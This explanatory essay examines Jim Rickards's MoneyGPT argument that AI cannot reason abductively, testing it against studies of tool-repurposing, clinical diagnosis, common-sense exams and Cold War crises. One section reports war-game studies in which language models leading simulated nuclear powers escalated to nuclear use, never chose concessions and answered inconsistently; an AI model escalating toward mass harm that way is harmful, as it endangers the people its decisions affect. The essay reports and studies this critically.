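# Jim Rickards on the limits of AI reasoning: the argument of MoneyGPT and its evidence

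## What Rickards says AI cannot do

James Rickards (born 1951) is an American lawyer, financial writer and newsletter editor. In *MoneyGPT* (2024), he warns that artificial intelligence systems that run trading or weapons could turn an ordinary market fall into a collapse, and a military stand-off into a nuclear war. He also holds that AI is "just math", that computers lack the kind of reasoning most people call common sense, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, will therefore never come. He worries about people handing decisions to machines that are fast and persuasive but lack common sense, whereas many other warnings about AI concern machines that become too clever.

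The publisher's page for *MoneyGPT* says Rickards has law degrees from the University of Pennsylvania and New York University and a master's in international economics, and held senior posts at Citibank, Caxton Associates and Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). LTCM, a hedge fund, nearly failed in 1998, and Rickards was the principal negotiator of its Federal Reserve-sponsored rescue. "I was the lawyer", he said on the podcast The James Altucher Show (*Jim Rickards*, 2024), adding that he did not head the risk committee. He now edits *Strategic Intelligence*, an investment newsletter, and writes columns for the *Daily Reckoning*, where his remarks on AI usually come with advice to hold fewer stocks and more cash or hard assets such as gold.

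Rickards claims some direct experience of AI. He told Altucher, "I built AI models for the CIA", and described them as predictive models that searched market data for signs of coming terrorist attacks. The publisher's biography lists him as an adviser on capital markets to the US intelligence community, which is consistent with his account, but it does not mention any models.

*MoneyGPT* has an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion. Chapter 1 covers stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, and what happens when trading programs react to one another. Chapters 2 and 3 cover banks, where a panic builds slowly and out of sight. Chapter 4 covers national security and the risk of nuclear war, and chapter 5 covers censorship, bias and AI systems' tendency to invent facts. The case against superintelligence comes in the conclusion. Rickards told Miles Franklin Media (2026) that he put it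 there because his editor "always insists on a happy ending", which in this book is that the machines will not take over.

### How a language model is trained

The "GPT" in the title stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the design behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is one kind of large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Given "the score was tied after nine, so the game went to extra", a half-trained network might assign some probability to each of "time", "innings" and "cheese". The training program compares these probabilities with the word that followed in the text, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make "innings" slightly more probable. Repeating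 this over trillions of tokens makes the network very good at continuing text.

In a second round of training, developers show the model examples of instructions carried out well, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or code that runs. Engineers write the training procedure that produces the model's parameters, but nobody writes out the rules of grammar or inference that the finished model will follow at any stage of training.

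The account Rickards gave Altucher covers roughly the first round. He said a model breaks text into tokens and arranges them in "clouds" according to how often they appear near each other. If token A is close to token B 95% of the time, a sentence that uses A should also use B. His example was baseball and extra innings. In the book he credits the breakthrough to the transformer, a 2017 design that looks at many word associations at once instead of one at a time, and to growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.7 trillion in GPT-4. He calls GPT-4 a thousand times larger than GPT-3, but by his own figures it is about ten times larger; the thousandfold gap is with GPT-2. The amount of text also grew. GPT-3's developers started with a 45-terabyte sample of the web and cut it to 570 gigabytes.

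### Two essays on Ukraine

Rickards opens the book with a test of AI writing. In the summer of 2023, *Foreign Policy* printed two unsigned essays on the war in Ukraine and Russia's earlier annexation of Crimea. One was by GPT-4 and the other by an undergraduate (a "high school senior", in the version Rickards told Altucher). Readers had to guess which was which.

Rickards says he needed only one sentence to tell the GPT-4 essay from the student's. The GPT-4 essay opened with "the geopolitical chess game" and a "shift in power dynamics", and he took two clichés that early to mean a program trained on millions of pages of foreign-policy prose. The student began with a plain fact about the size of the territory seized. Rickards still found the GPT-4 essay grammatical, informative and logical, called it "entirely passable", and gave it a C+. He gave the student a solid B for a broader view and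 better analysis.

The test is small, with one pair of essays and one grader who had already spotted the machine, and the model is now several generations old. Rickards writes that both essays were badly flawed because they left out what he takes to be the real cause of the war, fifteen years of Western provocation beginning with NATO's 2008 promise of membership to Ukraine and Georgia. That reading of the war is contested, and the marks for content depend on it. He blames the omission on GPT-4's training data and not on its algorithms. He calls the neural networks "well constructed" and says the processing will get better. But GPT-4 had trained on the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and similar outlets, which he regards as propaganda, and he concludes that its "true limitation" is that a system trained on propaganda will repeat it.

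So the limitation Rickards puts first in *MoneyGPT* concerns a model's source material. By his account, a model given better sources would have written a better essay. The student, who had read the same newspapers, made the same mistake. Rickards's complaint therefore does not distinguish human reasoning from machine reasoning, and it does not involve abduction.

### From "just math" to missing common sense

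The complaint about reasoning depends on an old distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. If every bank in town shuts on Sundays and today is Sunday, then the bank is shut. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to the next case. Someone who has seen the bank shut every Sunday this year concludes that it will be shut this Sunday. Abduction goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone who sees a queue round the block outside the bank on a Tuesday morning might guess that its depositors have heard it is failing.

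Rickards calls the last of these "abductive logic", which he takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and treats as the technical name for common sense. He also calls it "intuition", "gut instinct" and "a smart guess". *How AI May Escalate Geopolitical Conflicts*, Financial Sense's write-up of an interview about the book, defines abduction most carefully, as making intelligent guesses from incomplete information.

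This became his main charge against AI in the interviews he gave when the book came out. *A Stock Market Crash Is Bad But Nuclear Annihilation Is Far Worse* (Durden, 2024) quotes him in November 2024 as saying, "You can't teach a computer common sense. You can teach it rules." He told Financial Sense that AI is "just math", with no human brain inside it. He made the argument most fully in the Altucher interview in December, where he said there is nothing intelligent about artificial intelligence, since it only "creates associations". He said computers can manage induction, which fails when a counterexample turns up, such as a black swan in Australia, and deduction, which fails when a premise is false, and that engineers can work around both weaknesses. But of abduction he said, "They've never been able to program abductive logic."

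Taken literally, that remark is about the record so far. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said only that human habits such as buying when everyone else is selling "may be non-programmable". By the end he went further, arguing that a machine that tried to rule the world would be limited by electricity, processing speed and training text polluted by older AI output, but above all by its lack of common sense. According to Freedom Financial News, a newsletter that carries his work, he also argues in the book's chapter on nuclear war that nobody can program common sense into a computer.

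Rickards told Altucher that the book "does not bash AI", and he praised the use of AI to find drug treatments that an auditorium full of geniuses could not have found as quickly. He also uses the term very broadly, applying it both to GPT-4 and to the light on his refrigerator that signals when to change the water filter. When he says AI cannot do something, he generally means that no computer can.

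### The columns of 2025 and 2026

Rickards (2025) made a stronger claim the following summer in *Superintelligence Will Never Arrive*, a column that appeared by early July. He was answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected AI to produce "novel insights" by 2026. Rickards called this "all nonsense" and wrote that AI "does not think at all; it's just math". He listed several obstacles: polluted training text, the cost of energy, an Apple paper reporting that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, and a mathematical law, developed by his collaborator William Dembski and others, which he reads as proof that AI can find only information that already exists. The last obstacle, and the most important to his argument, was abduction, which he wrote that no developer "has ever been able to code". Elsewhere in the column he went further and wrote that common sense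 "cannot be programmed". As evidence he offered a contest in which small children beat a computer at drawing a circle, and he predicted that the result would never change.

Rickards's *Superintelligence is Beyond Reach* (September 2025) added semiotics, the study of signs and how they carry meaning, to the skills he said computers lack. He wrote that computers can do induction and deduction "within limits", but that abduction and semiotics are "non-programmable". He also denied that AI has any creative capacity: "It's just fast." He was inconsistent about superintelligence, writing near the start of the column that we won't see it "perhaps ever" and near the end that AI "will never be superintelligent". He did recommend smaller models trained on text that experts have picked for a particular job. This addresses the bad-data problem from the Ukraine essays, but not the lack of abduction.

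A year later, Rickards stated the thesis most bluntly in his column *The Real AI Threat* (23 September 2026). He was responding to a wave of alarmed coverage that followed an essay on the dangers of advanced AI by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Rickards suspected a campaign for regulation that only the largest companies could afford. He wrote that his own research showed that "superintelligence can never be achieved because it is impossible to program abductive logic". He explained abductive logic as gut feel or common sense, but did not describe the research.

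Four weeks later Rickards's wording was softer. In *When the Robots All Sell* (2026), dated 21 October, he wrote that superintelligence "may never be achieved". He said computers can find existing knowledge and solve complex problems at great speed, but whether they can create new knowledge as humans do "remains disputed". In 2025 he had said flatly that they could not. He now added "in my view" to the statement that only humans create genuinely new information, and he described Dembski's law as something its proponents argue, whereas in 2025 he had called it rigorously proved.

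This is not a retreat, since Rickards says in the same column that computers "can't function at that level", that the trillion dollars the industry is spending on the goal "will be wasted", and that behind a chatbot's friendly voice "it's all just math". He had also used both "perhaps ever" and "never" on one page in September 2025, so with "may never" he could just be varying his wording again. His shift on new knowledge is more credible, because there he replaced a denial with an acknowledgement that people disagree.

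### The argument in steps

Rickards has made this case in columns and conversation, a piece at a time. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. An AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking would have to be good at abduction.
2. Nobody can program abduction into a computer.
3. Superintelligence will therefore never come.
4. Some crises call for judgment of exactly this kind: a sound guess, from incomplete information, that the alarm is false or the panic has gone too far.
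5. A machine that decides alone in such a crisis will therefore fail.

Rickards seldom states the first step, presumably because he finds it obvious. The fourth rests largely on Cold War stories, above all that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. The claim that nobody can program abduction supports both his conclusion that readers need not fear superintelligence and his conclusion that AI is dangerous in a crisis and must be kept away from nuclear missiles. His other obstacles, including the cost of electricity, polluted training text and Dembski's law, are separate arguments that would still need an answer if somebody programmed abduction.

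## Whether abductive reasoning and common sense can be programmed

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the philosopher from whom Rickards takes the term "abductive reasoning", thought logicians had overlooked a third kind of inference. In an 1878 essay he explained it with a bag of beans. The rule is that all the beans in the bag are white, the case is that these beans came from the bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Someone who knows the rule and the case can deduce the result. Someone who pulls several handfuls from the bag and sees only white beans can infer the rule by induction. Someone who finds a few white beans on a table, next to a bag that holds only white beans, can guess that they came from the bag. This third inference goes from the rule and the result to the case. The guess would explain the beans on the table, but it could be wrong, since they could have come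 from somewhere else.

Peirce later turned this into a general schema, which the investment writer Laurence Siegel quotes in Advisor Perspectives' *The Sobering Limitations of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The conclusion is deliberately tentative and still needs testing. Peirce nonetheless called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea".

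The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the schema's second line, so somebody must have thought of A before the reasoning starts. Abduction therefore involves both inventing hypotheses and choosing among them. A doctor with a feverish patient just back from the tropics has to think of malaria, dengue, typhoid and ordinary flu before deciding which fits best, and may be good at choosing between diagnoses but poor at coming up with them.

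Common sense is mostly knowledge of how things and people behave. It helps with both jobs, but people also use it when there is nothing to explain, such as when they keep a hot pan off a plastic table. People who rely on gut feeling reach a belief without being able to say how. A trader who feels uneasy because this morning resembles forty earlier bad mornings may be doing induction.

Rickards uses all these terms for one thing. He has some support from Peirce, who thought people guess right far more often than chance would allow and attributed this to instinct. But if the terms name separate abilities, a computer could have one and lack another, and testing one would reveal little about the rest.

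### Larson's argument

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who worked on natural language processing, made the fullest version of Rickards's case in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that general intelligence depends on abduction, the kind of inference a hunter makes when he looks at tracks and droppings and forms a theory of where the animal has gone. Older AI programs applied rules, which is deduction, and machine learning finds patterns in data, which is induction. Larson argues that nobody can build abduction out of these two kinds of inference.

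Larson thinks the difficulty is the number of theories the hunter might have formed. "We guess, out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities," he writes in a passage that Advisor Perspectives quotes. Siegel adds that a computer would have to reject every hypothesis that requires the moon to be made of green cheese, and all others like it, which nobody could list in advance. People use a huge stock of everyday knowledge to ignore such hypotheses. AI researchers spent years trying to enter that knowledge into computers, down to facts such as "living humans have heads", but never came close to finishing.

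Larson concludes that there is no known way to program abduction. He leaves open whether someone will find one, and the "myth" of his title is the belief that human-level AI is bound to arrive. Rickards says programming abduction is impossible, a much stronger claim that decades of failure would not establish. Mind Matters, a website on natural and artificial intelligence, summarizes one argument for impossibility, William Littlefield's claim that AI attempting abduction would get stuck in an endless loop. But a programmer can tell a program to stop after a thousand candidate explanations, though it may then miss the right one, as people do.

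Researchers have programmed abduction, at least in a restricted form, so Rickards was wrong to tell Altucher that nobody had ever done it. Harry Pople published *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* in 1973 and later helped build INTERNIST-1, a program that diagnosed patients by looking for the diseases that would best explain their symptoms. From the late 1980s researchers developed abductive logic programming, which follows Peirce's schema quite closely. The programmer supplies rules, hypotheses the program may assume, and constraints. Given an observation, the program looks for hypotheses that, together with the rules, logically imply the observation without breaking a constraint. For example, if the rules are that rain wets the lawn and that the sprinkler wets the lawn, and the lawn is wet, the program proposes rain or the sprinkler. If a constraint rules out rain under a clear sky,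 and the sky was clear, it proposes the sprinkler.

Larson answers that such a program only tests, by deduction, candidates that a person has already listed. It can return a burst water main as an explanation only if somebody has put burst water mains in H. He seems right about these programs, which choose from existing hypotheses rather than inventing new ones.

It is much less clear that the argument applies to LLMs, which took off after Larson's book came out. They picked up everyday knowledge and possible explanations from text, without anyone entering either by hand. A current model asked why a lawn is wet will mention the water main unprompted. Abductive reasoning and common sense may be impossible to program in the sense that nobody can write down the rules, but the same is true of grammar, and LLMs write grammatical English. They should therefore be judged on how good their guesses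 are.

### The teapot experiment

Rickards's main evidence that the guesses are bad is a circle-drawing contest. His July 2025 column describes a computer competing against children aged three to seven, with a ruler, a teapot and an irrelevant object such as a stove. The computer "tried to draw a circle with a ruler" and failed, while the children traced the bottom of the teapot. When he retold the story in September, he called the computer "a supercomputer" and the children first graders. Neither column names the experiment, but the ages and objects match a study reported in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* by the University of California, Berkeley, psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023).

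That study used a multiple-choice test, so no one actually drew a circle. In what the researchers called the innovation task, they named a goal, took away the usual tool and offered three substitutes. For drawing a circle without a compass, the choices were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate the ruler with compasses, but only the teapot would work. In a separate imitation task, the researchers presented the same objects and asked which one went best with the compass. The expected answer was the ruler. The participants were 42 children, with an average age of 5.7, and 30 adults. The children watched animations of each problem. The models received the problems as text and answered each question six times, once for every order of the three options.

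| | Innovation task (picked the object that would work) | Imitation task (picked the associated object) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7% | 84.9% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude | 58.2% | 69.9% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 45.7% | 74.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 8.9% | 59.9% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The oldest OpenAI model scored far lower because it kept choosing the associated object, which is the mistake Rickards describes. GPT-4 picked the right object about three times in four. The children scored nine points higher than GPT-4 on the questionnaire, so Rickards has the ranking right, but he overstates the gap when he describes a machine that could not draw a circle.

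Rickards also dropped the caution in Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023). Its subtitle refers to what language models cannot do "(yet)", and the paper adds that other kinds of AI may come closer to the way children learn. The results also changed within months. The May preprint called language models "much less capable" than children at this task, but it did not include GPT-4. The October version did, and GPT-4 beat the next-best model by 17 points.

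The teapot task also probably doesn't test abduction, because the participant is looking for a means to an end, not explaining a surprising fact. Another experiment that Yiu and colleagues report in the same paper comes closer. It uses a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it, sometimes singly and sometimes only in combination. The light is the surprising fact, and the participant has to work out which blocks would explain it. Four-year-olds managed this after a few tries, but ChatGPT and two Google models failed when given descriptions of what the children had done and seen. This would have been a better example for Rickards, though it involves models as old as the others.

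The teapot result had already changed when Rickards predicted that it "will not vary in future contests". Five months earlier, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, had reported results on 20 new problems of the same type, each with a second tempting wrong answer. They wrote the problems from scratch so that no model could have seen them, and compared models with adults, a harder standard than children. In the first experiment, 100 British adults averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored 85% when told to assess each object separately before choosing, and 12 to 14 points below the adults when allowed only to name an object. In a second experiment, with 296 adults, people led by 88% to 86%. Their lead was wider, 79% to 71%, with nine objects to choose from instead of four.

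Asked what could replace a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, on the grounds that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it every time and compared the hair to bristles. Both models failed when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They tended to choose a peeler, while 80% of people chose the correct answer, a ruler, which is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues also asked the people how they had reached their answers. Most said they had pictured the scene, and about a quarter had reasoned about the objects' properties. Only 12% had relied on intuition, which Rickards says the task measures.

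More recent evidence is less favorable to the models. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on problems drawn from a set of 14,000. The models had to repurpose an object and say which part of it to use and why. A key can open a sealed box, for example, because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often named a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to get the part and its properties right. Larger models soon stopped doing better, and the GPT-5 family, which is strong at logic, was worse at finding new uses than Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model. The researchers built their answer key with an LLM's help, so some answers marked wrong might work in practice. Still, the study suggests that choosing the teapot from a list of three is easier than working out which part of an object to use and why.

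### Guessing what is wrong with a patient

In 2020, Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues ran an early direct test of abduction in language models. They gave models the beginning and end of a very short story and asked what had happened in between. When the models only had to choose the more likely of two explanations, the best scored 69%, against 91% for people. The models did worse still when they had to write an explanation. About a year later, a newer model reached 87% on the choice task.

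Medical diagnosis is a more demanding test, and doctors have used it to judge computers since the 1950s. It's also close to what Rickards means by a smart guess from incomplete information. The strongest recent study is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers took 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department and gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the text of the records from three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the resulting lists of possible diagnoses without being told who had written them, and could hardly ever tell whether a list came from the model or a physician. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

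| | On arrival (triage) | Seen by emergency doctor | Admitted to ward or intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. If computers could do induction and deduction but not abduction, we would expect o1 to fall behind when it had to guess and catch up as the facts came in. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so it is an old model by now.

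This evidence is limited. Two physicians are a small sample, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. In a separate set of 20 teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones that kill people if a doctor overlooks them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) emphasizes this last result and adds that models do worst on rare and ambiguous medical terms, where the dangerous cases tend to be.

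Another critique, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, objects that text-only comparisons put physicians on the AI's "home turf", because doctors normally see and hear the patient. Part of this objection concerns tidy case summaries that clinicians write for teaching, and the emergency records were not tidy. But a nurse or doctor had still decided what to ask, examine and record. In Peirce's terms, a person noticed the surprising fact and o1 supplied the hypothesis. Noticing is a large part of the skill, and this experiment did not test whether a model can do it.

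A second study from the same month seems to suggest the opposite. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 textbook cases step by step. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis once they had the test results. They did worst at the first step, listing what might be wrong, where they often failed more than 80% of the time. That looks like a weakness in inventing hypotheses rather than in choosing among them. The researchers interpret it in roughly the same way, saying that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several open.

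Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. Rao and colleagues counted a list as a failure unless it included every correct answer and no incorrect one, while Brodeur and colleagues asked whether the right diagnosis was on it. Average accuracy across all the questions in Rao's study was between 81% and 90%, so many of the failed lists were probably close. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and no physicians took the same test, so the study cannot show that people would have done better. It is some evidence that models are weaker at listing all the possible diagnoses than at choosing the right one.

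### Easy questions, asked more than once

None of this shows that a model's common sense is dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from late November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants, building each family from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

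The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every family of questions. But when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 86%. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do and what it did reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 16 of the questions are about everyday physics and common sense and 8 about cause and effect, so the exam mostly tests other skills, such as counting and following instructions.

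The best models usually get easy common-sense questions right but occasionally get one absurdly wrong. This differs from the fault Rickards describes, because models that simply lacked common sense would fail the same easy questions every time. Occasional failures could be just as worrying for someone deciding whether to leave a machine in charge, and perhaps harder to guard against, since a model that passed a check yesterday may fail one today.

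### Abduction or an imitation of it

Rickards could accept all these scores and reply that a model that has read millions of case reports is only imitating the doctors who did the abductive reasoning. Yiu and colleagues take a similar worry seriously. A correct exam answer, they note, may show that a student understands the lesson or only remembers it, and only new problems can show which.

Memory does not explain the models' results on the new problems tested so far. Gjerde's tool questions had never appeared anywhere. Brodeur and colleagues also used six diagnostic cases that their owners have never made public. The o1 preview model's median score on them was 97%, against 74% for physicians with their usual reference materials, though with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. On published hospital cases, the model did about as well on those that appeared after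 its training text ended (74%) as on earlier ones (80%), a gap that could easily be chance. But Qian and colleagues found that models did markedly worse as the use they had to discover became rarer, as one would expect if they rely heavily on their training text. The models probably draw on memory but also do something beyond it. It is hard to say more without a better understanding of what happens inside them, and nobody has a full account of how people reason abductively either.

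This question matters less to Rickards's predictions than it seems to. He, like nearly everyone else, uses "superintelligence" to describe what a machine can do. If an imitation of abduction finds the right disease more often than a physician does, it is good enough for the first step of his argument, and the claim that nobody can program real abduction no longer rules anything out. The distinction does matter if the imitation fails in situations unlike anything in the training text. Rickards could say that a financial panic or a missile alert is such a situation, and he might be right. But that would be a claim about how reliable a given model is in unfamiliar situations, which people can test and engineers can work on, and it would not show that AI can never reach superintelligence.

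## Why Rickards holds a limited AI to be dangerous in a crisis

Rickards thinks AI is overrated, but he also warns that it could start a nuclear war. These views are compatible because a machine can do damage in a job without being good at it. When the host of Miles Franklin Media suggested that AI will be dangerous because it works exactly as designed, Rickards agreed. A trading program set to sell after a 2% fall will do so even on a day when selling is ruinous, while a human trader might notice that this day is different. If no computer can have that kind of judgment, as Rickards believes, then a firm that replaces the trader with a program removes its only safeguard.

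The argument therefore depends on people trusting the machine more than they should. Rickards thinks talking with these systems encourages this, because users start treating Siri and Alexa as friends or confidants and forget how often such systems are wrong.

### Petrov and Perroots

Rickards draws his main evidence from two Cold War episodes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was responsible for passing warnings to his superiors. He thought the United States would open a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that Oko had flaws. He correctly judged the alarm to be false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

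Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already nervous, partly because of a computer model called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American power. Its designers assumed that the further the United States pulled ahead, the more likely it was to strike first. Some Soviet officers believed the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces began to prepare. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, saw the preparations and chose not to escalate.

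Financial Sense puts these events in the wrong order, with Petrov's alarm "later in 1983" than the exercise, and makes both more dramatic than they were. In its account, Oko issued an automatic launch order and Petrov kept it from his superiors. But the word "launch" on his screen described what the Americans had supposedly done, and the decision to retaliate belonged to leaders well above him. Petrov also called headquarters to report a malfunction. Financial Sense has Perroots halting the exercise, but he was not running it. As intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, he advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response to the Soviet one.

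The corrected versions still partly support Rickards. Petrov later described a gut feeling and admitted he had not been certain. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the American officers had acted correctly on instinct, without guidance. Historians still disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war.

Petrov's reasoning can also be written as a calculation, though. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000. Suppose an attack had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a five-missile alarm, since a real attack would almost certainly be bigger, and that a quiet night had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one by mistake. These figures are only illustrative. Before the alarm, the odds were about 100,000 to 1 against an attack. The alarm is ten times likelier if there is an attack than if there isn't, so it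 shortens the odds by a factor of ten:

100,000 to 1 ÷ (1/100 ÷ 1/1,000) = 10,000 to 1 against an attack.

Any computer can do this sum. Petrov added the idea that the satellites might be wrong and a rough sense of how likely that was. Oko's designers built it to detect launches, not to weigh competing explanations. His story is a good reason not to let a sensor start a war, but it doesn't show that a program could never account for sensor error.

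The answer also depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of an attack. A Soviet general who believed VRYAN might have put that chance at 1 in 100 that night. The same calculation then gives roughly a 9% chance that the missiles were real, and a frightened government might have acted on that. No formula supplies the initial estimate, so Rickards is right that somebody has to use judgment.

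But judgment also helped cause the second crisis. Soviet officers saw an unusually realistic exercise and used abduction to infer that it hid an attack, and they guessed wrong. Rickards describes people who guessed right, so his examples can't be used to estimate how often human intuition makes a crisis worse.

### Language models in war games

Researchers can't test how a language model would have acted in Petrov's place in 1983, but they have put models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Freedom Financial News presented the results as support for Rickards's claim that AI lacks common sense.

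In each game, two models led rival states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

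In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike. Eight of the options were concessions, starting with a purely symbolic one, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, in about 7% of moves. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the simulation, which includes random accidents, raised to the maximum.

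This looks like what Rickards predicted. Freedom Financial News quotes him as saying that an AI in charge of nuclear weapons would follow the logic of escalation but "lack the ability to de-escalate", and that two such systems facing each other could produce a "flash nuclear war" too fast for anyone to stop.

The rules of the game explain much of this, however. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A side that made a concession usually lost territory. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect who won. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario included the line "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and a warning that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the country would lose its allies if it backed down.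 A model that launched under these instructions may have understood them well.

The first-strike scenario also leaves out the decision that made Petrov famous. Its premise is that there is credible evidence of an imminent attack, and none of the player's 30 options is to check whether the evidence is wrong.

Payne answers this kind of objection by pointing out that the same briefings produced very different behavior. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, so the prompts did not dictate the outcome. But because of this restraint, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model. In scenarios with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the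 rest of the scenario. Still, GPT-5.2's behavior looks more like a response to incentives than an inability to tell when to stop.

The games do contain some bad judgment of the kind Rickards has in mind. In one, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it gave this possibility too little weight and then predicted only a threat on the very turn that the strike came.

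Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data. This explanation is close to Rickards's complaint about the Ukraine essay, that a model repeats the slant of its sources. If it is right, better sources might help, but they would not fix a permanent lack of common sense.

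Models are much less aggressive when there is no game to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 crises written by experts. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

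Less reassuringly, the models' answers were inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Three of the eight models gave nuclear answers more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models tested escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, while a prompt stressing law and self-determination reduced escalation. Jensen and colleagues report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

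This supports Rickards's advice better than Payne's 95% figure does, because nobody should give a launch decision to a system whose answer may depend on the language of the question. But it is an argument against unreliable advisers, and it would hold even if the models were excellent at abduction at their best.

### Ten funds with the same rule

Rickards's warning about markets rests on the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what works for one person will work for everyone. His example on The James Altucher Show was a baseball fan who stands up to see over a tall man's hat. The fan gets a better view until the people behind stand up too, and soon the whole stadium is standing and nobody sees any better than before. Selling everything at the start of a panic and buying back at the bottom can also be a good plan for one investor, but if everyone tries it, there are no buyers.

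Rickards sees a preview of this in the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones fell by more than 20% in a day. He blames portfolio insurance, a way of limiting losses on large stockholdings. In his account, insurers bought put options, which gain value when prices fall. The firms that sold them the options protected themselves by betting against stocks, which pushed prices down and led the insurers to buy more options. In fact, most portfolio insurers didn't use options but followed a formula for selling stock-index futures as the market fell, though the loop was much the same. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains, since stocks also plunged in countries where hardly anyone used it.

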